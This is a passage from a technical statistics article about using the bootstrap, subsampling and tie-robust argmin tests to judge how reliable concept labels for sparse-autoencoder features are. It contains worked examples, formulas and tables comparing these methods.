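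Suppose four of the top ten passages come from the same football website, though the feature responds to scores and rankings of every kind. About 98 percent of bootstrap resamples, and 94 percent of subsamples containing half the data, include at least one of the four. Resampling could therefore keep producing the description "football results" even if a new sample of text would have suggested something broader. If all the feature's strong activations come from the same sort of text, a different top ten makes little difference. Including weaker activations in the prompt reduces the dependence on the strongest ones, and labeling the feature on separate batches of text removes the shared passages.

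### Percentile cutoffs and tuned cutoffs

Accuracy and IoU require a cutoff between active and inactive inputs. A common rule counts the top 5 percent of activations as active, which puts the cutoff at the 95th percentile. The bootstrap works well for percentiles when the activations vary continuously around them, but most sparse-autoencoder features are zero on nearly every input.

If a feature is active on 1 percent of inputs, the 95th percentile of its activations is zero. Software that treats every activation at or above this cutoff as active will then count all inputs as active. The IoU of each concept equals the share of inputs that contain it, so the most common concept in the dataset is chosen as the label. If it is clearly the most common, it is also chosen in nearly every resample, and a label unrelated to the feature gets a frequency close to 100 percent. Counting only activations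 strictly above the cutoff avoids this error, although the "top 5 percent" then contains only 1 percent of the inputs.

For a feature that is active on almost exactly 5 percent of inputs, the cutoff becomes unstable. Jentsch and Leucht (2014), in *Bootstrapping Sample Quantiles of Discrete Data*, analyze the simplest case, the median of a series of fair coin flips recorded as 0 or 1. In a long series, the median is 0 about half the time. The bootstrap probability of a 0 median depends on which side came up slightly more often in the original series, and it converges to a random number uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Label frequency behaves the same way when two concepts tie exactly.

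With 10,000 inputs, a feature that is active on 5 percent of the population has 500 active inputs on average, with a standard deviation of about 22. The cutoff is zero in roughly half of fresh datasets. If a dataset has 478 active inputs, the cutoff is zero in about 85 percent of its resamples. Under the "at or above" rule, those resamples return the most common concept, and the rest return a concept that may fit the feature. At this sample size, the problem affects only features whose share of active inputs is within about half a percentage point of 5 percent.

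Some researchers instead tune the cutoff, choosing the value at which the feature best predicts a concept. The error of a tuned cutoff shrinks only with the cube root of n, so halving it takes eight times as much data, compared with four times for a mean. The reason is that the true score is nearly flat around its peak. Moving the cutoff a small distance δ away from the best value lowers the true score by an amount proportional to δ². The same move changes the classification only of the inputs that lie between the two cutoffs, so the noise in the comparison is proportional to √(δ/n). The two are of similar size when

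$$\delta^2 \approx \sqrt{\delta / n}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \approx n^{-1/3}.$$

Within that distance of the best cutoff, chance largely decides which value scores highest.

Cattaneo, Jansson and Nagasawa (2020), in *Bootstrap-Based Inference for Cube Root Asymptotics*, explain why the naive bootstrap fails for a cutoff chosen to minimize classification errors, one of the cases they cover. Resampling reproduces the noise correctly, but it replaces the smooth peak of the true score with the dataset's jagged score curve, and the jaggedness does not fade at the scale that matters. They ran simulations on the maximum score estimator, a related method that chooses a linear rule for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. With 1,000 observations, nominal 95 percent bootstrap intervals contained the true coefficient only 62 to 65 percent of the time. Their correction replaces the jagged curve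 with a smooth parabola estimated from the data, and one version of it raised coverage to 94 to 96 percent.

In several dimensions, the maximum score estimator resembles a search for the direction in activation space that best separates inputs with a concept from inputs without it. Seijo and Sen, in *Bootstrapping Manski's Maximum Score Estimator*, expect that its bootstrap distribution does not converge as data accumulate. They base this on numerical evidence and on a result in *Inconsistency of bootstrap* (Sen, Banerjee and Woodroofe, 2010) about the standard estimator of a decreasing probability density, which is another cube-root problem. One step of that result relies on simulation rather than proof. A search that maximizes a smooth function, as logistic regression does, normally avoids this difficulty.

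A tuned cutoff does less damage to labels than one would expect from these coverage figures. Because the score is flat near its peak, a cutoff error of size n^(−1/3) lowers the score by only about n^(−2/3). With 1,000 inputs, that is on the order of 0.01, compared with 0.03 for ordinary sampling error. The cutoff can vary a good deal while the winning concept stays the same. The danger is greater for a researcher who publishes the cutoff with a bootstrap margin of error or applies it to other data. This reasoning assumes a single best cutoff. Two distant cutoffs that score almost equally well create another near-tie.

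### Rare concepts and repeated inputs

If only one input in the probing dataset contains a concept, about 37 percent of naive resamples contain no example of it. In those resamples, the concept's IoU is zero and its AUROC is undefined, so it cannot be chosen as the label. Its label frequency therefore cannot exceed about 63 percent, even if it describes the feature perfectly. With two examples the maximum is about 86 percent, and with three it is about 95 percent. A researcher who accepts only labels above 95 percent therefore excludes every concept with fewer than three examples.

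Fresh datasets can also miss a rare concept, so some of this instability is real. If a concept occurs on average once per dataset and wins whenever it is present, its replication probability is 63 percent. But its label frequency depends on how many examples the dataset happens to include. The 37 percent of datasets with no example give a frequency of zero, another 37 percent have one example and give 63 percent, 18 percent have two and give 86 percent, and the remaining 8 percent have more and give at least 95 percent.

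Scores for rare concepts can also look far too certain. If a concept has only one example, its AUROC is the share of other inputs that activate the feature less strongly. If that example has the highest activation in the dataset, AUROC is 1 in every resample that contains it, so the estimated uncertainty is zero even though the score depends on one input. Among 1,000 irrelevant concepts with one example each, about one will have an AUROC above 0.999 by chance.

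Resampling the inputs that contain the concept separately from those that don't would keep the example in every resample, but this would only hide the problem, and it is impractical for thousands of overlapping concepts. A better safeguard is to set a minimum number of examples per concept before looking at the activations, although the pipeline then can't identify a feature that responds to something very rare.

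Repeated inputs cause a different problem for written descriptions, which many pipelines score on passages not used to write them, to guard against overfitting. If a researcher draws a naive resample and then splits it at random into one half for writing and one for scoring, about 39 percent of the passages in the scoring half will also have a copy in the writing half. Scores in the resamples will therefore tend to be too high. Splitting the original data first and resampling within each part prevents this overlap.

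The copies in a naive resample can also distort the statistic being calculated. Bickel and colleagues give the example of a statistic that equals 1 if any two observations are identical and 0 otherwise. For continuous data it is always 0, but in a naive resample of any reasonable size it is almost always 1. A pipeline that removes duplicates before it labels a feature has a similar problem, because it discards the copies and is left with about 63 percent of the intended number of inputs.

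Real corpora contain repetition, such as standard legal text or many passages from the same article. The naive bootstrap treats these inputs as independent, so it underestimates how much scores vary. Suppose 10,000 passages come from 500 articles, 20 from each, and the evidence for one concept over another has a correlation of 0.1 between passages in the same article. The true variance of the score difference is then 1 + 19 × 0.1, or 2.9, times the bootstrap estimate, and the standard error is 1.7 times as large. If the two concepts are exactly tied, one label comes first in more than 95 percent of resamples in about a third of datasets, compared with a tenth when the passages are independent. Resampling whole articles, each with all its passages, corrects this.

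## What smaller resamples repair and what they do not

When the bootstrap fails, the usual remedy is to draw fewer observations in each resample. A researcher with 10,000 inputs would repeat the labeling on resamples of perhaps 1,000, drawn with replacement (the m-out-of-n bootstrap) or without it (subsampling). This corrects label frequency when two concepts tie exactly. But it also lowers the frequency of labels that should have a high frequency, and when there are only two candidate concepts, it adds no information beyond the naive bootstrap.

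### Why drawing fewer inputs helps at a tie

In the earlier dataset, 100 inputs separate "dog" from "wolf" and happen to favor "dog" 58 to 42, although the two concepts tie in the population. "Dog" wins about 94 percent of naive resamples. A resample one-tenth the size contains about ten of the separating inputs. The average lead of "dog" falls from 16 to 1.6, in proportion to m, but the scatter around it falls only from 10 to 3.2, in proportion to √m. "Dog" now wins about 69 percent of resamples, counting ties as half a win for each concept. As m/n shrinks toward zero, the lead becomes negligible relative to the scatter, and the frequency approaches the correct 50 percent.

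The resample size m must still grow with n. If "dog" really is better, its lead relative to the scatter increases with √m, so it will come out ahead in nearly every resample when m is large enough.

Bickel and colleagues proved a general result for subsampling. Let θₘ be the true probability of some outcome, such as a win for "dog", on a fresh dataset of m inputs, and let θ̂ₘ be the share of all possible subsamples of size m that have this outcome. If m grows while m/n shrinks to zero, then

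$$\hat\theta_m = \theta_m + O_p\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\right),$$

which means that the typical error is at most a constant times √(m/n). Small subsamples overlap little, so a dataset of n inputs supplies roughly n/m separate datasets of size m. A cheaper variant cuts the data into exactly n/m blocks and labels the feature once on each, but Bickel and colleagues show that this is noisier. With ten blocks and an exact tie, the frequency has a standard deviation of 16 percentage points, compared with 13 for the full set of subsamples of a tenth.

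But the researcher wants θₙ, and the result concerns θₘ. Bickel and colleagues acknowledge this change of goal and say it makes sense only if the two share a limit. They do at an exact tie, where both are 50 percent, and for two concepts with fixed, different scores, where both approach 100 percent for the better one. Politis and Romano (1994), in *Large Sample Confidence Regions Based on Subsamples under Minimal Assumptions*, showed that subsampling needs little else. The suitably scaled statistic must have a limit distribution, but no single rate of convergence has to hold for all populations. That lack of uniformity is a problem when two concepts are close but not tied.

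### Gaps of intermediate size

In a naive resample, as Hall and Miller showed, the observed gap between two candidates takes the place of the true one. Their theorem for the m-out-of-n bootstrap replaces this random error with a systematic one. The errors of the original dataset drop out, but the true gap, measured against sampling error, shrinks from √n(θₖ − θⱼ) to √m(θₖ − θⱼ). Rivals therefore look closer than they are. The estimated distribution of candidate j's rank is still correct in the limit if, for every rival k,

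$$\sqrt{m}\,|\theta_k - \theta_j| \to \infty \quad \text{or} \quad \sqrt{n}\,|\theta_k - \theta_j| \to 0.$$

Every gap must be either far larger than 1/√m or far smaller than 1/√n. In between, the method generally gives the wrong answer.

Suppose the full dataset has n = 10,000 inputs, each resample has m = 100, and gaps are measured in standard deviations of the per-input difference between two concepts' scores. The troublesome gaps run from about 0.01 to somewhat above 0.1. A gap of 0.03 is three standard errors on the full dataset, so the better concept scores higher on 99.9 percent of fresh datasets of that size. On 100 inputs the same gap is 0.3 standard errors, and the better concept scores higher in about 62 percent of resamples on average.

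Hall and Miller checked the boundary by simulation. They ranked ten variables with equally spaced means and set the spacing to 0.2(10/m)^α, where m was the smaller of 10√n and n. As n grew, the 90 percent intervals narrowed toward a single rank for α below 0.5 and widened toward all ten ranks for α above 0.5, as though the order were random. At α = 0.5 their width changed little, as the theory predicts.

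Hall and Miller prove a similar result for the top candidates in lists much longer than the number of inputs. It requires the top candidates to be virtually tied, all others to be well below them, and the errors of the tied candidates to be roughly independent. Near-synonyms violate the last condition because they share most of their errors. They also propose resampling each candidate's data separately, which worked better in their simulation with 200 weakly correlated variables and 50 observations but would be a poor choice for synonyms. If "sofa" and "couch" each have an accuracy of 90 percent on 10,000 images and disagree on 40 of them, separate resampling would make the standard error of their difference almost seven times too large.

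### Choosing the size of the resample

A small m gives a poor approximation to the limit, and a large m lets the accidents of the dataset back in. Hall and Miller express the trade-off for a fixed number of candidates. The squared error of the estimated rank distribution is approximately

$$\frac{C_1}{m} + \frac{C_2\, m}{n},$$

where C₁ and C₂ are positive constants. This is smallest at m = √(C₁n/C₂), so the best m is of order √n, and the error itself is then of order n^(−1/4). Hong and Li (2020), in *The Numerical Bootstrap*, obtain the same orders for functions with a kink, such as a maximum. Accuracy at this rate is costly, since halving the error takes 16 times as much data.

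The constants are hard to estimate, so Hall and Miller suggest a practical rule. For each pair of candidates, the researcher divides the observed gap by its standard error and then by √(log n). Treating the result, g, as the true standardized gap, the researcher chooses m to minimize

$$\sum_{\text{pairs}} \int \left[\Phi\!\left(\sqrt{m/n}\,(g + z)\right) - \Phi(g)\right]^2 \phi(z)\,dz,$$

where φ is the standard normal density. The integral is the expected squared error of the resampling frequency for that pair. Dividing by √(log n) shrinks small gaps, which may be accidental. With 10,000 inputs the divisor is about 3, so an observed lead of three standard errors counts as one. The rule is consistent if every true gap, in standard errors, either vanishes or outgrows √(log n), which again leaves out the near-ties in between. Hall and Miller also say that the divisor is not the only one that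 would work, although the chosen m is fairly robust to such changes in practice.

For labels, the sum over pairs is a further drawback. A list of 1,000 concepts has almost 500,000 pairs, nearly all of which concern positions far below the top. The chosen m therefore suits the ranking as a whole but may not suit the choice of the first-ranked concept. When candidates greatly outnumber observations, Hall and Miller suggest reporting results for several values of m. The value of m then sets how sensitive the analysis is to near-ties.

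Their numerical evidence favors smaller resamples. One simulation used 1,000 observations of ten variables, five with a mean of 1 and five with a mean of 0. Because the top five were tied, each should have occupied each of the top five ranks equally often. Resamples of 300 came closer to this than resamples of 1,000, but they did not fully remove the distortion. For any two tied candidates, the one ahead in the dataset also ranks higher in an average of 75 percent of full-size resamples and 66 percent of resamples 30 percent as large.

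Hall and Miller also ranked 75 schools in New South Wales, Australia, by the share of final-year exams in which students earned a credit. The naive 95 percent intervals for a school's rank were more than 14 places wide on average. Their rule set m at 35.5 percent of each school's number of exams, which made the intervals 58 percent wider on average, and the widest covered 81 percent of the possible ranks. Nobody knows the true distribution of these ranks, so only the theory supports the wider intervals. The intervals would widen somewhat even without ties, because drawing 35.5 percent of the exams makes the errors in the scores 68 percent larger.

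### The two-concept formula with smaller resamples

For two concepts with a standardized gap of h, the naive label frequency of the better one is Φ(h + Z), where Z is the standardized error of the original dataset. With smaller resamples it becomes

$$\Phi\big(a(h + Z)\big), \qquad a = \begin{cases} \sqrt{m/n} & \text{with replacement} \\ \sqrt{f/(1-f)} & \text{without replacement,} \end{cases}$$

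where f = m/n is the fraction drawn. Hall and Miller use the first version to derive their rule. The second follows from the same reasoning, because a subsample shares its inputs with the full dataset and so strays less from it. If σ² is the variance of the score difference for one input, a subsample's difference varies around the full dataset's with variance σ²(1 − f)/m, instead of σ²/m. The figures below are calculations from these formulas, not results of an experiment.

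| Resampling scheme | a | Average frequency of a tied leader | Chance that a tied leader passes 90% | Average frequency of the better concept at h = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of inputs, without replacement | 3 | 90% | 67% | 99.8% |
| 50% of inputs, without replacement | 1 | 75% | 20% | 98% |
| Naive bootstrap | 1 | 75% | 20% | 98% |
| 10% of inputs, without replacement | 0.33 | 60% | about 0.01% | 83% |
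| 10% of inputs, with replacement | 0.32 | 60% | about 0.005% | 82% |
| 100 of 10,000 inputs, with replacement | 0.10 | 53% | practically 0 | 62% |

Subsampling half the inputs gives a = 1, so it reproduces the naive bootstrap. Halving the sample doubles the variance of the score difference, but each half is part of the full dataset, so the variance around the full-dataset difference is again σ²/n. At an exact tie, the leader's frequency is therefore still uniform between 50 and 100 percent. Half-samples are common, for example in stability selection, a method for choosing variables, but they don't make label frequencies more reliable at ties.

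Larger subsamples are worse because each is nearly the same dataset as the original. A researcher who repeatedly removes a random tenth of the inputs and redoes the labeling might find that the label hardly ever changes, even if two concepts are tied. In a tie, the concept that leads in the full dataset would stay ahead in 90 percent of these checks on average, and in more than 90 percent of them for two-thirds of datasets.

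Resamples of size m = n/10 return a tied leader about 60 percent of the time on average, much closer to the correct 50. But they return a clear winner, with h = 3, only 82 percent of the time on average, although fresh datasets return it 99.9 percent of the time. As an estimate of replication probability, this frequency has a root-mean-square error of 12 percentage points at an exact tie, compared with 29 for the naive bootstrap. At h = 1 both errors are about 25 points, and at h = 3 the error is 20 points for the smaller resamples and 5 for the naive bootstrap. Which method is better depends on the gap, which the researcher does not know.

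The two frequencies also contain the same information. Both depend on the data only through the observed lead, h + Z, so each is a fixed transformation of the other:

$$\text{new frequency} = \Phi\big(a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{naive frequency})\big).$$

At m = n/10, a naive frequency of 90 percent becomes 66 percent, 95 percent becomes 70, and 99 percent becomes 77. Accepting labels above 70 percent in the smaller resamples is therefore the same rule as accepting labels above 95 percent in naive ones, and makes the same errors on the same features. A researcher who keeps the 95 percent threshold and changes only the resample size becomes more cautious, but raising the threshold would have the same effect. Smaller resamples can, however, distinguish large leads better when the number of resamples is limited. Labels that lead by four and six standard errors would both usually win all of 100 naive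 resamples, while at m = n/10 they would win about 90 and 97. Dividing the lead by its standard error shows the same difference without resampling.

With more candidates, the new frequency is no longer a simple transformation of the old one, and it can be even further from the truth. Suppose one concept leads each of 999 equally good rivals by three standard errors, and all 1,000 scores have independent errors. The leader wins on 83 percent of fresh datasets. It averages 41 percent in naive resamples and only 4 percent in subsamples a tenth the size of the dataset, where some rival almost always scores higher by chance. Real concepts overlap, so the drop would usually be smaller, but a long list of candidates and a small m can still give an excellent label a frequency near zero.

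### Rare concepts, synonyms and top passages

The formula assumes roughly normal errors, and small resamples of labeled inputs often break that assumption. If a concept occurs in ten inputs, more than a third of resamples one-tenth the size of the dataset contain no example of it. The concept would need about 30 examples before its frequency across resamples could reach 95 percent, compared with three under the naive bootstrap. Resamples of order √n, the size suggested by theory, are even harder to use. With 10,000 images, "sofa" and "couch" might disagree on 40. A resample of 100 contains none of those 40 about two-thirds of the time, so the two words get equal scores. Software that breaks ties by alphabetical list order would return "couch" in these cases.

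Hong and Li's numerical bootstrap suggests a way to keep the rare examples. It draws full-size resamples and magnifies how far each one departs from the original data. Let Pₙ be the observed distribution of the data and Pₙ* that of a resample. The method recalculates the statistic at

$$P_n + \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,(P_n^* - P_n),$$

with ε shrinking to zero more slowly than 1/√n. For labels whose scores are simple averages, such as accuracy, this means multiplying each score's change by ε√n, adding it back to the original score and choosing the highest result. With ε = 1/√m, the two-concept frequency is the same as for resamples of size m, so the statistical limits remain, but few rare concepts drop out. Hong and Li's theorems concern numerical estimates, so nobody has yet established how the method performs on labels.

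Their theory does cover the highest true score in a list. When the leading gap falls in the intermediate range, the lower confidence limit for that score stays valid but is lower than necessary. For smooth functions, a good choice of ε also makes the method more accurate than subsampling, with an error of order 1/√n instead of n^(−1/4). But the method fails for the largest observation in a sample, where subsampling works.

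Subsampling is therefore a natural choice for pipelines that write descriptions from the strongest activations. In the earlier example, four of a feature's top ten passages came from one football website. At least one of them appeared in 98 percent of naive resamples, but in only 34 percent of subsamples containing a tenth of the data. Any given passage appears in both of two such subsamples 1 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for naive resamples. Descriptions from subsamples therefore vary more like descriptions from separate datasets, each a tenth as large as the original. A subsample's top ten passages come from roughly the top hundred in the full dataset, so their activations are weaker, which alone may make the description broader.

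### Why consistency does not ensure correct error rates

Proofs of consistency usually fix the population and let n increase. To be reliable in practice, an error rate must instead hold at a given n for every population that might have produced the data. *Asymptotic Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (Andrews and Guggenberger, 2009) defines a test's asymptotic size as the limit, as n grows, of its highest false-rejection rate over all populations in which the hypothesis is true. When a statistic's limit distribution jumps as some parameter changes, tests based on subsampling or the m-out-of-n bootstrap often have an asymptotic size above their nominal level, even if the error rate converges to the right value for each fixed population.

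In an early version of this work, Andrews and Guggenberger (2005) illustrate the cause with a mean that cannot be negative. The researcher estimates it by the sample average, or by zero if the average is negative. If the true mean is 0.15 and the standard deviation is 1, the estimate is zero in about 7 percent of datasets of 100 observations. In subsamples of ten, it is zero about 32 percent of the time, because averages of fewer observations vary more, which has the same effect as moving the true mean closer to zero. Rescaling the subsample estimates corrects their overall spread but not this difference in the shape of their distribution.

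The gap between the actual and nominal size of subsampling tests varies widely. In a related problem with a second parameter near a boundary, nominal 5 percent tests had asymptotic sizes of about 10 percent for a symmetric two-sided test, 50 percent for either one-sided test and 52.5 percent for a test with equal tails. In some other problems, the actual and nominal levels agreed. Andrews and Guggenberger (2009), in *Incorrect asymptotic size of subsampling procedures based on post-consistent model selection estimators*, found a more extreme failure when researchers use the data to choose a model and then estimate a parameter. The lowest coverage of subsampling intervals over all populations tends to zero, whatever the nominal level, and the same holds for the m-out-of-n bootstrap when m²/n shrinks to zero. They advise against both methods in that setting. Labeling is a different setting,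 but the result is a reason not to assume that a subsampling interval accounts for an earlier choice.

Label frequency has the same kind of jump, since the replication probability of the better concept tends to 100 percent as n grows for any fixed gap but is 50 percent at a tie. With m = √n, a concept that leads by three standard errors wins an average of 62 percent of resamples when n is 10,000, 54 percent when n is a million and 51 percent when n is 100 million. Its replication probability is 99.9 percent throughout. The raw gap shrinks as n grows, so this doesn't contradict the consistency theorem, which holds the gap fixed. But it means no sample size is large enough to make the method accurate for every pair of concepts.

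For two concepts, this error is at least on the side of caution. A tied leader almost never reaches 90 percent when m = n/10, so a high frequency remains strong evidence, but many sound labels also fall short of 90 percent. The tests that Andrews and Guggenberger examined can make the more dangerous error of rejecting true hypotheses too often.

Andrews and Guggenberger also proposed two corrections. *The Limit of Finite Sample Size and a Problem with Subsampling* (2005) describes a hybrid test, which uses the larger of the subsampling cutoff and the conventional one. This removes the excess error in some problems and only reduces it in others. *Hybrid and Size-Corrected Subsampling Methods* (2009) develops the hybrid test and a second correction, which adjusts the cutoff until the worst-case error rate is correct. The second correction is simple to apply to two concepts with m = n/10, because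 the worst case is an exact tie. To limit the chance of wrongly accepting a given concept to 5 percent, the cutoff must be a frequency of 70 percent, which is equivalent to the naive bootstrap's 95 percent rule.

### Scaling and the automatic choice of m

Researchers who want an interval for a score, rather than a frequency for a label, have to rescale the results of small resamples. The right factor depends on how quickly the estimate's error shrinks as n grows, and is √n for a mean, n^(1/3) for some tuned cutoffs and n for the maximum of a uniform sample. Dalitz and Lögler (2025) present *moonboot*, software for the m-out-of-n bootstrap that can estimate this factor from how the variance of the resampled results changes with m, but they found the estimates unreliable. For a rank correlation whose true factor is n^0.5, the average estimate of the exponent from 500 observations was 0.29 with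 one range of trial values for m and 0.51 with another. The better range for that statistic was the worse one for the mean, so they recommend working out the factor separately.

Dalitz and Lögler also compared three automatic rules for choosing m, using subsampling without replacement on 10,000 simulated datasets for each setting. The minimum-volatility rule selects m from a range in which the interval's endpoints hardly change. Its nominal 95 percent intervals never approached 95 percent coverage, and for one estimator they covered the true value only about 70 percent of the time even in large samples. The selected m stayed proportional to n, although the theory requires m/n to shrink as n grows. The other two rules compare the distributions of the rescaled estimate at different values of m and select the m where they differ least. Both approached the correct coverage as n grew. They recommend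 the faster of these two, by Bickel and Sakov, though the m it selected varied considerably between datasets.

These rules assume that the rescaled distribution settles down. Near a tie, a label's frequency settles only by approaching 50 percent. Suppose a researcher applied the Bickel-Sakov rule directly to two labels, with n = 10,000 inputs and no m below 100. By the two-concept formula, the rule would choose an m close to 100 if the observed lead were just under 2.3 standard errors, and m = n if it were just above. A very small change in the evidence would then move the reported frequency from about 59 to 99 percent.

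The choice of m matters less for a well-behaved statistic. Banerjee and Chakrabarty (2025), in *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators*, proved that the method works for medians and other percentiles with any m that grows more slowly than n, provided the data have a smooth density near the percentile and tails that are not extremely heavy. A very small m still makes the approximation worse. Their result is for studentized estimates, which are divided by their own estimated standard error. They regard studentizing as essential in practice because the unscaled distribution depends on unknown quantities. A researcher can studentize one concept's lead over another, but cannot studentize the label itself.

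Where the naive bootstrap already works, smaller resamples usually only lose precision. In Dalitz and Lögler's simulations with a mean, smaller resamples matched the naive bootstrap only with more than about 2,000 observations and a lucky choice of the resample size m. The difference in accuracy between two concepts chosen in advance is also a mean, so a researcher can compute a naive bootstrap interval for it and check whether the interval includes zero.

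## Methods that stay valid under ties

The bootstrap gives a sound interval for the difference in accuracy between two concepts that a researcher chooses in advance, but a labeling pipeline uses the scores to select the winning concept. Methods that stay valid under ties either use one part of the data to choose which concepts to compare and another part to compare them, or use a margin of error wide enough to hold for every comparison at once. They report a set of labels, which contains only one label when the data clearly separate the leading concept from the rest.

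### Testing each concept against its strongest rival

Kim and Ramdas (2025), in *Locally minimax optimal and dimension-agnostic discrete argmin inference*, test separately whether each candidate is the best. The best candidate is the one with the smallest average, such as the lowest error rate, but the same steps find the largest if the signs are reversed. For a score averaged over inputs, such as accuracy, the procedure is as follows.

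1. Split the n inputs at random into a selection half and a test half.
2. For a given concept, find its strongest rival, which is the other concept with the highest score on the selection half.
3. For each input in the test half, subtract the concept's score from the rival's. Let D̄ be the average of these differences and σ̂ their standard deviation. Drop the concept if

$$\frac{\sqrt{n/2}\;\bar{D}}{\hat\sigma} > z_{1-\alpha},$$

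where the cutoff z is 1.645 for 95 percent confidence.

4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for every concept, and report all those that remain.

The test stays valid under ties because it is one-sided. Suppose "dog" is one of several concepts tied for the highest true score. Any rival picked on the selection half has a true score no higher than that of "dog", and the test half was not used to pick it. The test therefore drops "dog" in at most about 5 percent of datasets. A list of 20,000 concepts contains more possible rivals, but each concept is still compared with only one of them on fresh data, so the cutoff stays at 1.645.

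This example uses invented scores for a dataset of 2,000 images, 1,000 in each half. The table shows the number of images on which each concept matches the feature.

| Concept | Matches, selection half | Strongest rival | Matches, test half | Rival's lead, test half | Standard error of lead | Lead ÷ standard error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 906 | wolf | 910 | −10 | 8 | −1.25 | keep |
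| wolf | 911 | dog | 900 | 10 | 8 | 1.25 | keep |
| cat | 872 | wolf | 865 | 35 | 15 | 2.34 | drop |

Each standard error is roughly the square root of the number of test images on which only one of the two concepts matches, which is 64 for "dog" and "wolf" and 225 for "cat" and "wolf". The researcher reports the set "dog, wolf". The usual pipeline would have returned "dog" alone because it had five more matches in 2,000 images. The set can never be empty under this rule, because the two leading concepts on the selection half are compared with each other and at most one of them can be excluded.

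The method assumes that the inputs are independent draws from one population. If many passages come from the same article, the researcher should keep each article within one half and treat it as a single observation. The method also relies on a normal approximation for each difference. Kim and Ramdas need little more than a finite variance for this, and they allow strong correlation between candidates. For accuracy, their condition requires enough test inputs on which the concept and its rival disagree. If "sofa" and "couch" disagree on 40 of 10,000 images, only about 20 fall in the test half, which is rather few. A sign test avoids the approximation. If the two concepts tie, each of the 20 images is equally likely to favor either one, so the researcher drops "sofa" only if "couch" matches on at least 15.

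### What the set covers and how large it is

Each best concept is guaranteed at least about a 95 percent chance of being in the set, but the chance that the set contains all of them can be lower. When Kim and Ramdas simulated five tied candidates, the set contained all five in about 80 percent of datasets. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of candidates restores 95 percent coverage for the whole group, but it is overcautious. A two-step version first screens out poor candidates and divides only by the number left, which brought coverage to about 96 percent. For near-synonyms, the guarantee for each concept separately is probably enough, since a reader who sees "sofa" loses little if "couch" is missing.

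The main drawback of splitting the data is lower power. Suppose a concept is worse than the best by three standard errors on the full dataset. On half the data the gap is only 2.1 standard errors, so the test drops the concept about 68 percent of the time, provided the best concept was picked as its rival on the other half. A test on all the data would drop it 91 percent of the time, but the researcher would have to choose the pair in advance.

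No method can avoid large sets altogether. Kim and Ramdas show that their test reliably drops a concept if its true score falls short of the best by a large multiple of

$$\sqrt{\frac{\max(1, \log \tau)}{n}},$$

where τ is the number of concepts that make the best one hard to find. These are clearly worse than the best, yet close enough to it that the selection half might mistake one of them for the strongest rival. Kim and Ramdas also prove that no method with the same coverage can reliably drop a concept whose shortfall is a small enough fraction of this amount. Near-ties therefore lead to sets of several labels under any valid method.

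The choice of rival also affects power. The simple rule picks the rival with the highest score, while a noise-adjusted rule picks the one whose lead is largest relative to its standard error. In one simulation with 1,000 observations and 100 strongly correlated candidates, the test correctly dropped an inferior candidate in 50 percent of datasets under the simple rule and 93 percent under the adjusted rule. The adjusted rule should suit concept lists, where synonyms have highly correlated scores.

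A single random split also makes the result partly arbitrary, because another split may give a different set. Averaging the test over ten splits reduces this problem, and it raised power in most of the simulations. However, with 100 candidates and 1,000 observations, the averaged test took about 11 seconds on one processor core, compared with 0.01 seconds for a single split. At those rates, a million features would take about four months with ten splits and about three hours with one.

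### Comparing every rival at once

Mogstad and colleagues estimate the differences between one candidate and each of its rivals without splitting the data, then build intervals that have a 95 percent probability of covering all the true differences at once. If two intervals lie wholly on the side where the rival is better, at least two rivals truly rank above the candidate. Intervals wholly on the other side limit how low the candidate can rank.

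Their example compares five places in the United States by children's chances of moving up the income scale. Trenton ranks third, with an estimate of 0.433. Only Linton, at 0.608, is clearly better, and only Albany, at 0.331, is clearly worse, so Trenton's true rank is between 2 and 4. Only Linton could rank first, but four of the five places could rank in the top two. A researcher could use the same approach to list every concept that might be among the three best labels for a feature.

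The bootstrap can set the width of these intervals, even though it fails for the ranks. The researcher resamples the data, records how far each difference moves from its original value, and uses the largest movement relative to its standard error to set the width. This uses only the spread of the resampled differences, which the bootstrap estimates correctly for averages whether or not there are ties.

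With 1,000 concepts whose errors are independent and equal in size, the joint margin is wide: a rival must lead by about 3.5 standard errors before the researcher can drop a concept. The split test requires a lead of 1.645 standard errors on half the data, equivalent to 2.3 on the full dataset. With only two rivals, the joint margin is about 1.9, so splitting is the worse choice. Correlation also narrows the joint margin, because the bootstrap accounts for it. In the simulation with 100 strongly correlated candidates, the rank method dropped the inferior candidate in 98 percent of datasets, slightly more often than a single split with the adjusted rule.

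Rank sets can be much less informative when the list is longer. Mogstad and colleagues obtained fairly narrow rank sets for the 50 most populous commuting zones (areas within which people live and work), but when they ranked all the zones in the country, they often could not tell whether a given place was relatively good or bad.

Zhang, Lee and Lei (2024), in *Winners with Confidence*, also use all the data, but they compare the candidate with a weighted average of its rivals instead of a single rival. Kim and Ramdas describe the method as combining cross-validation with exponentially weighted comparisons. For each input, the rivals' weights depend on how well they did on other inputs. *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability* (2025) explains why this helps. When two rivals are nearly tied, a single input can change which one is ahead, but it changes the weights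 only slightly. The researcher must tune how strongly the weights favor the leading rivals. If the weights favor them too strongly, the method in effect picks a single rival again, and if too weakly, poor rivals dilute the comparison.

Like the split test, this method is designed to cover each best candidate. But in Kim and Ramdas's simulations, it wrongly dropped one of four tied leaders in about 7 percent of datasets instead of 5 percent. In another simulation, it had more power than any other method when there were 10 candidates, but almost none when there were 1,000.

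Kim and Ramdas also compared the methods on data from two student competitions, where each model's answer to each test case was right or wrong. These data have the same form as accuracy scores for labels, with models in place of concepts and test cases in place of inputs. The table gives the average number of models in each 95 percent set.

| Method | 2023: 44 models, 183 test cases | 2024: 39 models, 1,236 test cases |
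|---|---|---|
| Split test, averaged over 50 splits | 17 | 20 |
| Exponentially weighted comparison | 33 | 25 |
| Rank confidence sets | 39 | 29 |
| Separate tests with a Bonferroni correction | 41 | 30 |
| Model confidence set | 43 | 37 |

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of rivals. The model confidence set, by Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011), repeatedly removes the worst candidate until the rest are indistinguishable. It aims to cover all the best models together, so its sets should be larger than if it covered each one separately. Kim and Ramdas describe a gap in its proof, which Johanna Ziegel pointed out to them. The proof assumes that each test is valid for a group of models fixed in advance, but the data determine which models remain at each step.

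Even the smallest set in 2024 contained half the models. Label sets could be as large if a concept list has many close competitors and the dataset has only about a thousand inputs.

### Stable output without coverage

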